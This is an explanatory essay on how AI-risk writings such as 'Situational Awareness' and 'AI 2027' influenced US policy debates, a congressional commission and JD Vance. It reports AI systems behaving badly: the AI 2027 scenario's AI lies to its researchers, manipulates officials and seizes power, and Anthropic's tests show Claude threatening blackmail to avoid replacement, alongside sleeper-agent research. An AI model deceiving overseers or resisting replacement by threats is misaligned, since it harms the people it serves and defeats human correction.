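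### The essay's dated forecasts

The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) compares his forecasts with events up to May 2026. It finds that most forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most about government had not.

| Forecast of June 2024 | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models beat GPQA, a test of PhD-level science | Within a generation or two | Held: 94 percent by May 2026, up from about 60 |
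| Models outpace many college graduates | 2025–26 | Held for many kinds of intellectual work |
| Key breakthroughs leak to China | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Hard to settle from public evidence |
| Models do the work of an AI researcher | End of 2027 | Partly true; not yet due |
| Washington's mood turns somber | 2026–27 | Partly true |
| Government AGI project | 2027–28 | Not yet due; few signs of the predicted form |
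| Superintelligence | 2030 | Not yet due |

Some of the successful predictions are less impressive than they look. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that someone who followed chip analysts and company presentations could have worked out most of the infrastructure forecasts. Aschenbrenner's prediction about models that think for longer was more impressive, because he described them before anyone had released one.

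The forecast about leaks is difficult to check because successful espionage stays secret. DeepSeek released R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length, in January 2025, only months after o1. The blog post treats R1 as evidence that methods spread through published papers and reverse engineering. If so, locking down the companies would have protected less than Aschenbrenner hoped. His description of their weak security has held up better. A later forum post, *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, credits him and others with pointing out that AI companies are far from able to keep out a determined state. In *Security*, a talk about protecting AI data centers and weights, a leader of a task force of around 40 people said its goal was to make the highest level of protection achievable within three years.

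By May 2026, most of the essay's predictions about government had not come true. The AI companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the democracies had not formed a coalition to build AGI. Aschenbrenner had also urged the US to build its computing clusters at home rather than in dictatorships, but in November 2025 the Trump administration authorized the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A month later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell powerful H200 chips to China if the US government got 25 percent of the revenue. The White House probably would not have made these decisions if the essay had persuaded it.

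The blog post is a little harsh in counting nationalization among Aschenbrenner's failed predictions, because he had expected something closer to defense contracting. Anthropic did sign a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and its model Claude became the first that the government authorized for classified networks. Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 borrowed the language of the Manhattan Project, but it directed the Energy Department's laboratories to use AI for science and left the companies separate. These are small steps toward what Aschenbrenner described. In July 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* still analyzed a government takeover of AGI development as a scenario.

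Aschenbrenner's most accurate prediction may have been about what would alarm officials. He expected a frightening demonstration to change the mood, and one of his examples was AI that hacks critical systems by itself. Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability made Amodei's audience in Washington more receptive in 2026, roughly fit that example. *Dawn of the "national security" tier of AI*, a forum post from that year, speculated that the government would respond with a kind of partial nationalization. But officials can become alarmed without merging the AI companies. Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology also give little reason to trust his forecasts about politics, because computing power followed a trend he could measure, while the decision to sell chips to China depended on who was president.

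### The investment fund

Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, buys shares in companies that should gain from AI, such as chipmakers and power producers, and bets against industries that could fall behind. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investor Nat Friedman. According to Fortune, the fund grew to more than $1.5 billion and gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of 2025.

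Kannegieter warned about the financial incentive in August 2024, when Aschenbrenner was still raising money. Fortune reports that many AI safety researchers felt he had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch to investors. A former OpenAI governance researcher told the magazine that some people very worried about existential risks from AI think he "sold out". One former OpenAI researcher said that many people agreed with Aschenbrenner's arguments but disapproved of him stoking a race with China, or raising money on AGI hype "even if the hype is justified".

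The conflict of interest also extends to government policy. Aschenbrenner told officials that the government would have to spend heavily on chips and electricity, and in 2025 his fund held shares in the chipmakers Intel and Broadcom and the power company Vistra. Early that year it also disclosed about $459 million in options that would pay off if Intel's shares rose. They rose that summer, after the government invested in Intel and Nvidia agreed to buy a $5 billion stake. Observers disagree about whether the fund was skilled or lucky, but the episode shows how much it can gain from government policy.

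Sholto Douglas, a friend and former roommate who works at Anthropic, told Fortune that Aschenbrenner's fund is part of his "theory of change". Douglas argued that Aschenbrenner gets people in finance to listen by betting his own money on his forecast. A spokesperson said that nearly all of Aschenbrenner's net worth is in the fund, which is good evidence that he believes what he wrote. He still has a conflict of interest, because he profits from government spending on AI whether or not he is sincere. The fund's returns don't confirm his date for AGI either, since chip and power shares can rise on the spending boom alone.

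## The commission that asked Congress for an AGI Manhattan Project

On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published an annual report that put a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI at the top of its list of key recommendations. Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" had predicted a government AGI project five months earlier. The timing makes it possible that it inspired the recommendation, as people often say, but nobody has published evidence that any commissioner had read the essay, and one commissioner has said that he put the idea forward himself.

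### What the commission asked for

Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. Party leaders in the House and Senate appoint its 12 members. The executive summary of USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) describes a year of six public hearings with 59 witnesses, classified and unclassified briefings, and trips to Taiwan, Japan and three US military commands. All 12 members voted for the report, which made 32 recommendations on subjects from biotechnology to cheap online imports and marked ten as the most important. With so many recommendations in the report, the unanimous vote doesn't show that every member had thought hard about AGI.

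The recommendation takes up less than a page of the chapter on technology, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The commissioners want Congress to "establish and fund" a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and they list two steps. Congress would give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would assign a "DX rating", the higher of two priority ratings for defense orders, to goods that AI developers need. Suppliers have to fill DX orders ahead of all others, so orders for the project's chips and equipment would take priority.

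The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, but also said they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equaled people would meet the first part of the definition and fail the second, so Congress could not tell from it when the program had succeeded. The commission also did not specify a budget, deadline or lead agency. Michael Kuiken, one of the 12 commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

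### How little the report argues for it

The full report is 793 pages long and mentions AGI only where it recommends the program. The chapter's section on AI covers chips, cloud computing, models, data and military uses, and most of its evidence points to an American lead. Engineers and industry insiders told the New York Times in early 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman put the gap at two years. China could not make enough of the advanced chips it needed, and censorship threatened to hold back its models. But some analysts thought that two Chinese models had roughly caught up with GPT-4 by June 2024, and China's share of top AI researchers was growing fast.

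None of this concerns AGI. The chapter comes closest with China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, but a country can want to lead an industry without trying to build AGI. When the report came out, Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the commission had published no evidence for that.

The section on AI also contains basic mistakes. It mentions a "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model", though OpenAI is a company. The staff listed in the USCC summary are mostly analysts of trade, economics, security and foreign affairs. Probably they wrote the chapter from their usual material and one or more commissioners then added the AGI proposal, which would explain why the proposal has so little to do with the chapter.

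The commission could have secret evidence of a Chinese AGI program, since it receives intelligence briefings and puts some findings in a classified annex. But Kuiken's reasoning makes this less likely, because someone who had seen such evidence would have had a better argument than the one he gave. He told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them.

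### Looking for traces of the essay

The commission's text is current to October 11, 2024, so the commissioners had four months to read Aschenbrenner's essay. If the essay shaped the recommendation, the report might cite it, repeat a distinctive phrase, or include some of his particular demands, or a commissioner might recall its influence.

Neither the essay nor its author appears in the chapter's section on AI or in the roughly 250 endnotes that support it. The words "situational awareness" occur there once, in their ordinary military sense, in a passage about how AI could help Chinese commanders. The recommendation has no endnotes, so a missing citation there means little. But the rest of the section cites informal sources, including Substack newsletters, Medium posts and a tweet, so the staff would probably have cited a widely shared online essay if they had relied on one.

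The recommendation's content doesn't match Aschenbrenner's well either. His most urgent demand was to stop China from stealing American algorithms and models, which should have appealed to a commission on Chinese threats to national security, but the recommendation contains nothing about protecting AI companies. It also leaves out his date of 2027, his forecast of superintelligence, and his hope for a lead long enough to allow some caution. The two texts share the idea of a national effort in which the government works with private companies, and a comparison to the atomic bomb that many other people had made.

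Kuiken and Randall Schriver, by then the commission's vice chair, discussed the proposal with Axios in February 2025. Neither man mentions the essay in the published excerpt, which the reporters edited and condensed. Kuiken might still have read it, or heard its argument from someone who had. But the record doesn't show that the essay circulated among the commissioners, or that they read or cited it.

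### Other possible sources

Kuiken's own account is the best clue to where the proposal came from. He spoke of the time "when I put this idea on the table" with his fellow commissioners, so he proposed it, but the remark doesn't show where he got the idea. He compared the program to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, both of which he described as contracts with industry to reach a goal. Asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the US government have the capability than China's.

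Kuiken's views reflect knowledge of how the federal government buys things. He had been national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, who as Senate majority leader held closed meetings with the heads of AI companies in 2023. With that background, Kuiken could have picked up the expectation of AGI from the companies or from Senate colleagues, as Buchanan did in the White House.

In the chapter's endnotes, the staff also cite Sullivan's September 2022 speech about the lead in chips, which mentioned the Manhattan Project. They cite a White House meeting on September 12, 2024, too, where officials talked with AI and data center companies about how to build data centers faster. The recommendation names almost the same kinds of companies. The meeting took place a month before the commission's cutoff date, so it could have affected the recommendation's details even if Kuiken already had the main idea.

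China's history of state technology programs may have contributed to the recommendation. The USCC chapter describes Project 596, the national program that produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964, and later state programs modeled on the same approach. After reading several pages about China spending heavily on chosen technologies, a commissioner might well conclude that the US should do the same.

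While serving on the commission, Helberg advised the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells AI software to the military. He also gave an opening statement at the hearing the chapter draws on, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). The hearing took place on February 1, four months before the essay appeared, so the commission was interested in AI before the essay came out. But the chapter cites the hearing's witnesses only on Chinese investment, military AI, online propaganda, quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries, and not on AGI. The hearing therefore explains why there was a chapter on technology, but not why the recommendation at the front of it was about AGI.

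### How Gladstone AI connected the texts

The belief that the essay led to the recommendation may come partly from later writers mentioning the two together. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises the government on AI risks, published *America's Superintelligence Project* in April 2025. One paragraph of it links to the commission's report, Ivanka Trump's post and the essay, using each for a different purpose.

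The commission's report is their strongest example of "growing calls" for the government to help secure AI research, because it makes a formal recommendation to Congress. They also write that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto" brought it into the mainstream. The link to Ivanka Trump's post comes between the other two links and apparently supports the claim that the idea became mainstream, though the text beside it doesn't name her.

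The Harrises don't claim that the essay influenced the commission through the president's daughter, though this paragraph could easily be read that way. Their remark about Silicon Valley makes the essay less important as a source, since the idea was already going around among people the commissioners could have met.

A few pages later, the Harrises discuss the essay at greater length. They summarize its argument about computing power and automated research, then turn to the prediction they care about most, that a frightening demonstration or attack will get the security agencies' attention. Proposals that now seem outrageous, up to nationalizing the research, would then reach the president. The Harrises cite Aschenbrenner to support a view they already held. By their account, conversations with friends at OpenAI had convinced them by 2020 that AI was a national security problem, and they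 had worked on the new report for 12 months, so they began it around April 2024, before either the essay or the recommendation appeared.

The commissioners asked for money and speed, while the Harrises and the more than 100 specialists they interviewed worried mainly about theft and sabotage. The Harrises concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies, so "there is no lead for us to lose" until the companies are secure. They also worried about data center parts made in China, whether anyone could control a superintelligence, and who would give it orders.

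This is much closer to Aschenbrenner's argument than anything the commission wrote, but the similarity is not evidence that the Harrises borrowed from him. They had published warnings from AI company employees about weak security in March 2024, three months before his essay, and writers who talk to the same worried employees will often reach the same conclusions.

Gladstone's report shows that the idea of a national project reached Congress by a second route. The Harrises spoke to dozens of congressional offices to find out what lawmakers would accept and how far opinion would have to move. They name none of the offices and don't report whether anyone there had read the commission's recommendation or the essay. They also stand to gain if lawmakers accept a national project, since their company advises the government on AI security and would probably find work in it.

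### The reply in "Superintelligence Strategy"

In March 2025, a month before Gladstone's report, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had published an argument against the kind of project the commission wanted. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had led an earlier national commission on AI, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers and the Pentagon. None of them was indifferent to competition with China.

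*Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that superintelligence could give one country power over all the others, and argues that a rush to build it would therefore provoke China. If Chinese leaders believed that an American project might soon leave them defenseless, they would have a strong reason to stop it first. They could start by spying on the project and sabotaging its software, and in the extreme case bomb its data centers. The US could hardly hide the project, because it would need huge buildings and a great deal of electricity.

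"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country refrains from a bid for dominance because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt. The paper recommends that the US rely on this deterrence, keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states, and build up its own chip manufacturing. It shares the commission's concern with American strength, but it argues that openly racing for superintelligence would put that strength at risk.

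Their paper is good evidence that prominent people close to the government took the idea of a Manhattan Project seriously enough to argue against it, but it doesn't show whether Congress did. The paper also gave officials who disliked the proposal a security argument for rejecting it, although no official has publicly cited it for that purpose.

### What Washington did with the recommendation

At first very little happened. In February 2025, Axios reported that Congress was busy with a large tax and spending bill, and that neither Congress nor the new administration was eager to regulate AI. The commissioners were still presenting their report to lawmakers and officials. Schriver hoped that DeepSeek's success, which had just alarmed Washington, would strengthen the case for tighter export controls, which already had many supporters.

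By December 2026 Congress had not created the program. The annual defense bill that became law in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. That is a sign that lawmakers took AGI more seriously than before, though a committee to study AGI is a much smaller step than a crash program to build it.

Trump's Genesis Mission order made the comparison with the Manhattan Project but did not adopt the commission's AGI proposal. The proposal did not become policy even after Helberg, a commissioner who had publicly defended it, joined the administration in 2025 as the State Department's senior official for economic affairs.

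The next item on the commission's list, a request that Congress end the duty exemption for imported packages worth less than $800, fared much better. Trump ended the exemption for Chinese goods in May 2025, and two months later Congress voted to repeal it altogether. Unlike the AGI program, repeal already had manufacturers, unions and members of both parties campaigning for it, so the commission may have made little difference there either.

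## Vice President Vance and "AI 2027"

JD Vance is the most senior US official known to have read one of these texts while in office. In May 2025, seven weeks after the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, he said on a New York Times podcast that he had read it. Moments later he asked whether China would keep going if the United States paused. People who had wanted officials to read the scenario disagreed about whether this was a success or a failure. The plot matters to that disagreement because its characters face the same question about China.

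### How the team made its forecast

Kokotajlo, who led the project, is a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting initiative at the research organization RAND. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, which advises policymakers, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the team's material as an engaging story, and his prose is probably one reason busy people finished it. He introduced the scenario to his readers in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten.

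Kokotajlo had written a rougher scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step. The team admits that he also got many things wrong.

Through the end of 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and the team considers this part much better grounded than the rest. In 2027 the scenario departs from those trends because AI is by then speeding up the research that produces better AI. The team measures this effect with a multiplier. At 1.5, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for delays, such as waiting for experiments to finish, but excludes the gains from using more chips. The team thinks those gains make up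 about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 1.5 would speed up overall progress by about a quarter.

The fictional company reaches 1.5 in early 2026. The multiplier then climbs steeply, as the summary on the AI 2027 website shows.

| Milestone in the story | Multiplier | Time needed for a normal year of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 | 3 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | About 2 weeks |
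| Superhuman remote worker | 100 | Under 4 days |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | About 35 hours |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | Just over 4 hours |

Such speeds could not last long. If human researchers would have run out of better algorithms to find after five to ten years, a hundredfold speedup would reach that point in about 18 to 36 days. The larger multipliers are also judgments, since nobody had automated AI research when the team chose them. The team called the pace of events in 2027 roughly its median guess and thought events could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower. At the slowest pace, that year's events would last until the end of 2031.

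The team's tabletop exercises presumably influenced the story's politics more than its technology, because trend lines can't show how a president would react to the theft of an American model.

Lifland told AXRP that the timeline in "AI 2027" was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, that median had moved to 2028, so Vance read a scenario that placed AGI a year earlier than its lead author then expected. By August 2026, 16 months later, Kokotajlo's median had moved to about 2030, so by his estimate AGI was no closer than when the scenario came out.

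### The story and its two endings

"AI 2027" centers on OpenBrain, an invented American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain builds enormous data centers and uses its models mainly to improve its own research. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind because China has only 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI. In mid-2026 China's leader nationalizes AI research and starts sending most new chips to a single site beside a nuclear power plant. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, and the US government increases its control over the company.

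By then OpenBrain's researchers mostly watch while AI systems do the research. The systems have developed goals that nobody intended and plan to make their successors loyal to them. Researchers discover that an AI has been lying about research into how models work internally, apparently because the results would expose it. The news leaks and causes an outcry.

OpenBrain's leaders and senior defense officials then have to choose between continuing at full speed and going back to a less capable model. The evidence against the AI is frightening but inconclusive. China is only a few months behind, and the people making the decision would lose power if they slowed down.

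In the "race" ending of "AI 2027", development continues and the government deploys the AI throughout the military and the civil service. The AI encourages this by citing competition with China whenever people hesitate. It oversees the construction of a huge number of robots, and once it has enough of them, it kills all humans with a biological weapon. The United States built this AI while it was winning the race.

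In the "slowdown" ending, the government combines the leading American AI projects under OpenBrain and brings in outside researchers. The combined project switches to models whose written reasoning people can follow, catches the AI's deception, and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, a small committee of company leaders and officials. The committee holds power over everyone else and happens to use it fairly well. China's superintelligence is beyond human control, but it is weaker and accepts a deal that gives it resources in deep space.

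The team wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome. They did not recommend either, and they list a takeover by a small group among the dangers. Still, the hopeful ending depends partly on American strength, since the United States has more computing power than China and can bargain from a better position. A reader could reasonably conclude from "AI 2027" that racing is deadly, or that the US needs the biggest possible lead so that it can slow down without falling behind.

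### What Vance told Ross Douthat

Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo for his podcast on May 15, 2025. The transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), opens with questions about how fast AI is moving and when Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films, will be operational. Six days later Douthat published an interview with Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). Douthat and Vance had met at the American embassy in Rome after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV. In *AI #117*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced and discussed much of what Vance said about AI.

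"I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," Vance said, adding that he had not listened to the podcast. He named neither the paper nor its author, but he was almost certainly talking about Kokotajlo and *AI 2027*. The remark is good evidence that he read it, because he volunteered it and had no obvious reason to invent it. He mentioned no details of the plot. Douthat told him that anyone who had read the paper had got the gist, then asked his next question. Vance therefore never said what he thought of the scenario, how much of it he had read, or who had given it to him.

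The rest of the conversation suggests that Vance had not adopted the forecast in *AI 2027*. On jobs, he saw "a relatively slow pace of change" and did not expect mass job losses. In *AI 2027*, AI throws the job market for junior programmers into turmoil by late 2026 and surpasses people at every task a year later. Vance thought truck drivers might sleep more, spend less time staring at a highway and earn higher wages. Mowshowitz found this hard to take seriously, since self-driving trucks would presumably need fewer drivers.

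Vance was more worried about the social effects of AI. He said young people were already dating less, and he feared that millions of teenagers would come to prefer chatbots designed to keep them talking. He had discussed the subject with the pope that day. He also said that the world might "very soon" have no cybersecurity, so that nobody's bank account would be safe, and that AI might disrupt communications in space. He mentioned the paper right after listing these dangers, so he seems to have associated it with them. Hacking plays a large part in the scenario, but Vance would also have heard about it from many other people.

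Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, short of Skynet. He raised the arms race as an obstacle and said Vance had already described it. Vance said he didn't know. If the United States paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

Vance then turned immediately to the pope. He said the American government was not equipped to provide full-scale moral leadership on the changes AI would bring, but the church was. He hoped Pope Leo would take this on, and called it one of the most profound things the pope could do for the world. This did not address how Washington would know whether China had stopped training a model, which a pope can't determine even if he urges everyone to show restraint.

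### Whether the scenario failed or succeeded

Those who think the scenario failed point out that "AI 2027" warned about racing, yet Vance, its most powerful known reader, responded with the standard argument for racing. They add that policymakers who see a choice between pausing and beating China always reject pausing. If the scenario led officials to see the choice that way, it may have hardened them against regulation.

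For more than a decade, American policymakers have treated nearly every new technology as a competition the US must win against China, and most of them thought of AI the same way they thought of drones. Those who think "AI 2027" succeeded therefore find it remarkable that a single piece of writing led a vice president to consider a pause because AI might escape human control. They also think Vance raised a fair question, since a pause that only one side observes could be dangerous. Mowshowitz took roughly this view. He read Vance's answer as an opening bid, meaning that Vance might accept a pause if it were necessary and China joined in, and said it was much better than he would have expected.

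Vance's earlier speeches are strong evidence against the idea that he got the race argument from the scenario. On February 11, 2025, almost two months before *AI 2027* was published, he warned a summit in Paris that too much regulation could cripple the AI industry, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*. In a speech the next month, transcribed by The American Presidency Project, he said that Americans should not fear productive new technologies and should "seek to dominate them". He was already concerned about China before he encountered *AI 2027*, so at most the scenario failed to change his mind.

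The case that the scenario succeeded is also incomplete. Douthat introduced the idea of a pause, so Vance may have been willing to discuss it more because of a good interviewer than because of the scenario. There is also no earlier interview in which Vance rejected a pause, so his "I don't know" does not show that he changed his mind. His answer sounds more open than his speech in Paris, but people generally sound more open in a long conversation with a friendly columnist than in a speech to foreign governments.

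His answer also didn't address the scenario's main warning. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that on a visit to Paris in 2025, Vance compared AI to the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution, calling both dangerous in the wrong hands and incredible tools for liberty in the right ones. His fear of Chinese AI fits that comparison, because China would be the wrong hands. But in the race ending, the AI is in American hands and still kills everyone. Vance didn't say whether he found this implausible or less urgent than China.

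His question about China was still a good one, and "AI 2027" had not fully answered it. "AI 2027" says a race to superintelligence would end in war, a deal or the effective surrender of the weaker side, but in its slowdown ending the deal comes only after both countries have built superintelligence. The July 2026 sequel, which includes a joint delay, comes closer to an answer.

### Vance's statements in 2026

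In May 2026 Leo devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching, to AI, as Vance had hoped. He urged restraint that would not stop progress. Vance said that what he had read of it sounded "very profound", according to Political Wire's *Vance Calls Pope Leo's AI Warnings Profound* (2026), which quotes NBC News. The remark relates to the part of the Rome interview about the church, not the part about the scenario. Vance returned to Douthat's podcast in June, but the published conversation, *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*, deals mainly with a peace deal with Iran and Vance's book about his faith.

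Over the summer Vance talked more about money and power. In July he said the largest AI risk was a monopolist that dominated the field and influenced the government. He also wanted workers to have a say, and warned that a country where AI made only a few people rich would end up with communism, according to the news feed Newsquawk's *US VP Vance says we are trying to lower interest rates*. The company he feared, one that captures the state, resembles the committee in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. But Vance blamed the government's failure to use antitrust law against big technology companies in the 2000s, so his worry has a source much older than the scenario.

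Some of Vance's remarks in 2026 were moral or religious. He told graduates of the Air Force Academy that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". In early September, Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* reported that a burial ceremony for a retired AI model had made him very uncomfortable, and that he considered asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". These comments show real unease about AI, but mostly about how people treat it rather than what it would do to them, which was the concern in "AI 2027".

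Vance came closest to facing Douthat's question again in September, after Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow down and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that humanity could lose control of the future to AI. Trump dismissed such concerns as a hoax and part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026). Vance was milder, telling reporters that every technology has risks and that the administration wanted to regulate AI intelligently, but that Americans shouldn't be scared. He said it felt "a little bit weird" that AI companies were begging for regulation, and he suspected a Trojan horse.

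In the remarks that Sunil quotes, Vance objects to the companies' motives and doesn't mention China. He may not have changed his mind since Rome, because Douthat had asked about an emergency in which AI was already getting out of control, while the executives wanted to slow down in advance. Someone could consistently be unsure what to do in such an emergency and still oppose slowing down as a precaution. But if reading *AI 2027* had made him more open to slowing down, he had a good opportunity to show it that month, when the heads of two leading AI companies were warning about the dangers.

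His tone still varied. A CBN News headline on September 18 described him as warning of "Frankenstein" (*AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans*, 2026). At the end of the month, after a White House meeting with technology executives, he said that many Americans associated AI with Skynet seizing nuclear weapons and robots killing people. "That's just not gonna happen," he said, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). He was more worried about careless developers and hackers, and called hacking the most obvious harmful use of the leading models so far. He wanted to rely on competition and existing product liability law before creating a large new system of regulation.

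By then the administration had begun to say "super intelligence" where it used to say AI. When Vance uses the word, it no longer means a machine far more capable than the best humans. An official who talks about superintelligence in late 2026 may therefore just mean current AI such as chatbots, and the word alone does not show that he accepts the forecasts.

On December 1, Vance said in a speech at Samford University in Alabama that AI could turn Americans into "wage slaves in our own country". According to Semblen's digest of the news coverage, *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, he also complained that nearly all the people who make powerful models are extremely secular and progressive, and warned of AI censorship under the next Democratic president. His view of work was much gloomier than the one he had given Douthat. But his party had just lost the midterm elections, he was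 calling on Republicans to take inequality seriously, and reporters treated the speech as a test for a 2028 presidential campaign. These circumstances explain the change better than a scenario he had read a year and a half earlier.

Hacking is the only danger from the scenario that Vance has stressed both in Rome and in 2026, when he could point to what real models had done. In these remarks, he has not discussed the ideas that set *AI 2027* apart, such as AI that takes over AI research or hides its goals from its makers. He also still favors American dominance. In an interview with the radio host Glenn Beck, which appears in Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, he called staying ahead of China in AI critical for military defense.

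An effect on Vance's decisions would be even harder to detect, because the *AI 2027* team asked for nothing specific in 2025, so there is no particular order or budget line to look for. By contrast, Aschenbrenner asked for secure laboratories and the US-China commission asked for a funded program, and a researcher can check whether the government provided them.

### Other officials who read it

Jake Sullivan gave the other clear first-hand account. He did more with the scenario than Vance is known to have done, but he had left government by then. Vance, who was in office, may only have read it.

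The scenario reached people who work on national security law within twelve days of publication. On April 15, 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland discussed it on Lawfare's daily podcast, in Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*. Government lawyers and congressional staff were probably among the listeners, but the episode doesn't show which of them went on to read the scenario. The evidence is clearer for members of Congress, because their June 2025 hearing on AI and China produced a transcript. The emails and memos of Vance's staff, which could show who passed him the paper, will probably not be public for years.

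## What lawmakers cited in hearings on AI and China

On June 25, 2025, five weeks after Vance said he had read "AI 2027", a House committee that studies competition with China held a 100-minute hearing on AI. Nobody mentioned "AI 2027" or "Situational Awareness". Members discussed superintelligence, rogue AI and AI that designs its own successors, but they cited a film, news stories, company experiments and the hearing's witnesses.

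The official transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists three witnesses. Thomas Mahnken runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official and co-founder of Gladstone AI, was handling government affairs for the AI Policy Network. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Beall and Clark mentioned neither text, but they probably knew both well, so their silence doesn't show that the texts had failed to reach Washington.

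Peter Wildeford, who writes about AI policy, called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, quotes him approvingly but adds that most of the talk was about beating China. Both descriptions are fair, and only four of the 14 members who asked questions used the term AGI or superintelligence.

### The sources they named

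The table lists the outside sources that speakers named or showed. It leaves out bills, the committee's own investigation of DeepSeek, and figures for which no one gave a source.

| Source | Who used it | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Clip presented as *The Matrix* | Raja Krishnamoorthi | AGI could escape human control |
| News report about a bunker at OpenAI | Krishnamoorthi | AI developers are themselves afraid |
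| ABC 7 Chicago video | Krishnamoorthi | A Chinese robot dog can fire a machine gun |
| Claude's and DeepSeek's answers; DeepSeek's privacy policy | Krishnamoorthi | The Chinese model is less safe and sends data to China |
| Anthropic's blackmail and survival tests | Clark, Neal Dunn, Krishnamoorthi | AI may harm people to protect itself |
| Anthropic's "sleeper agent" research | Clark | Hidden behavior is hard to find |
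| Anthropic's Economic Index | Shontel Brown, Clark | AI is changing office work |
| Amodei's idea of a tax on AI revenue | Jill Tokuda | Companies should share the costs of AI |
| Pedro Domingos's book *The Master Algorithm* | Beall | China's leaders took AI seriously by 2018 |
| Think tank report on chip smuggling | Beall | About 100,000 AI chips reached China illegally in a year |
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | Beall | The US already has some rules |
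| Bill Gates's public remarks | Beall | AI could replace people in every job |
| A saying of Lenin's | Mahnken | Capitalists may arm their enemies |
| Politico analysis | Ritchie Torres | Ending tax credits threatens clean power |
| Seth Moulton's own *Boston Globe* article | Moulton | Rivals could set the rules for AI weapons |
| Daron Acemoglu's research | Ro Khanna | Taxes should favor hiring people over robots |

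Anthropic supplied more of this material than any other organization, which is unsurprising because one of its founders was testifying. Members themselves mostly chose material they could show on a poster or a screen. Each member has five minutes for questions, and a screenshot takes much less time to explain than a 165-page argument.

Beall's story about Domingos's *The Master Algorithm* illustrates how easily people overrate a text's influence. He recalled being at the Pentagon in 2018, watching Xi Jinping's New Year's speech, and noticing the book on the shelf behind Xi. He called it a very clear sign that Chinese leaders took AI seriously. They may well have, but a book on a shelf shows circulation at most, and an aide could have chosen it for the cameras.

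### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's experiment made the deepest impression of any source in the hearing. The company had asked Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model, to work as an assistant at a fictional company. It gave the model emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Clark told the committee that models from every major AI company behaved similarly in tests. He stressed that Anthropic had set up an extreme situation and had not seen such behavior in the real world.

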